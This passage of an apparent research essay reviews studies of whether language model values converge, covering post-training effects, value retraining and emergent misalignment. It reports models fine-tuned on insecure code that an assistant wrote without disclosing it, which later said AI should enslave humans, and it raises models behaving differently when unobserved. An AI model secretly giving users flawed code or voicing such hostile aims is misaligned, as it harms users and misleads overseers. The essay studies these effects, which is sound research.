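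Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, examined post-training on a larger scale. They asked 106 models questions based on the World Values Survey and placed the answers on ten dimensions, such as power, tradition and benevolence, alongside those of about 95,000 people. Models that developers had trained to follow instructions gave less varied answers than their base versions, and the centre of those answers had moved. In early Llama models the centre moved in a direction well away from the human average, while in Qwen models it moved almost straight towards that average.

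A base model and its trained version have learned nearly the same facts, so this is good evidence that post-training changes the values a model expresses. It also suggests that developers don't all push their models the same way. (Base models are poor at answering questionnaires, however, so some of the variety in their answers may be confusion.)

Zhang and colleagues use "convergence" to mean that one model's answers become more alike, which can happen while different models move apart. They also claim that advanced models share a narrow core of values, but their own figures cast doubt on this. They place Doubao 1.5 at a distance of 0.536 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.505, so the two models must be at least 0.969 apart. That is greater than the average distance between people in the study, which is 0.527.

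Wang and colleagues argue that post-training can't explain everything they found, since no developer would want a model that dislikes tedious work or real estate. This is stronger evidence that developers didn't intend these preferences than that post-training didn't cause them, because training often has unintended effects. Without base models to compare, the study can't determine whether post-training was the cause.

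### Changing values without raising ability

Mazeika and colleagues found it fairly easy to change a model's values while leaving its intelligence alone, which should be hard if intelligence determines values. They simulated an assembly of American citizens, using census data and a language model to play the members, and trained a small Llama model to match the assembly's preferences. The trained model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political bias visibly shrank. The share of open questions on which it chose its own highest-ranked option fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent.

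This training taught the model to give certain answers to certain questions, so it may have changed the model's answers more than its values. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and co-authors reported a much broader change after training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI. On selected questions that had nothing to do with code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

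Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something from the original examples about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

Later work made the effect stronger and easier to study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and co-authors produced it by training models from three families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Some of these models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of their answers were coherent. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect.

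Coherent answers don't prove that a model kept all its abilities, but it is implausible that a few thousand examples of bad advice made these models much less intelligent, or that a few hundred examples of good advice reversed such a loss. So at the level of ability these models have, intelligence doesn't prevent their expressed values from changing. A defender of value convergence can reply that current models aren't intelligent enough for their values to converge, or that a more capable model would notice that its new values were mistaken, and these experiments don't rule out either possibility.

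Emergent misalignment also suggests why models might resemble each other. The same kind of bad example had similar effects in several families of models, as if all of them had learned from human writing that people who are careless with others' safety tend to be bad in other ways too. Good traits may be linked in the same way, so that training a model to be honest also makes it kinder. That would make it easier to give models good values, but the links would come from human text and not from intelligence.

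### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to vary training text, post-training and ability independently. They could prepare two collections of text that contain the same facts but favorable portrayals of different values, such as ambition in one and quiet solitude in the other. They could then train models of several sizes on each collection and give each model one of two kinds of post-training that reward different values.

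| Main cause of the likeness | Same text, different post-training | Different text, same post-training | Both different, as ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common text | Alike | Different | Stay different |
| Common post-training | Different | Alike | Stay different |
| Intelligence | Grow alike with ability | Grow alike with ability | Grow alike |

Only the last column is a direct test of value convergence. Researchers would have to correct for noise, so that they didn't mistake better reading for growing agreement. They would also have to include outcomes people disagree about, and check that the models still acted on their choices when the models thought nobody was watching.

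The experiment would be expensive. Nobody has two large collections of text with no shared human values, so researchers would have to rewrite one, and models small enough to train many times may be too weak to show the effect. Researchers could more cheaply take two copies of an existing model, train them to have opposite values, and then improve both at mathematics and programming with rewards that depend only on correct answers. If many such pairs came to rank outcomes similarly as they improved, whatever their starting values, intelligence would be a plausible cause.

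That result could have another cause. The copies began as the same model, so further training of any kind might weaken the values the researchers had added and bring back the values the copies originally shared. The researchers would therefore need a second set of copies, given the same amount of training on exercises too easy to improve them. If the gap closed equally fast in those copies, greater ability would not be the reason.
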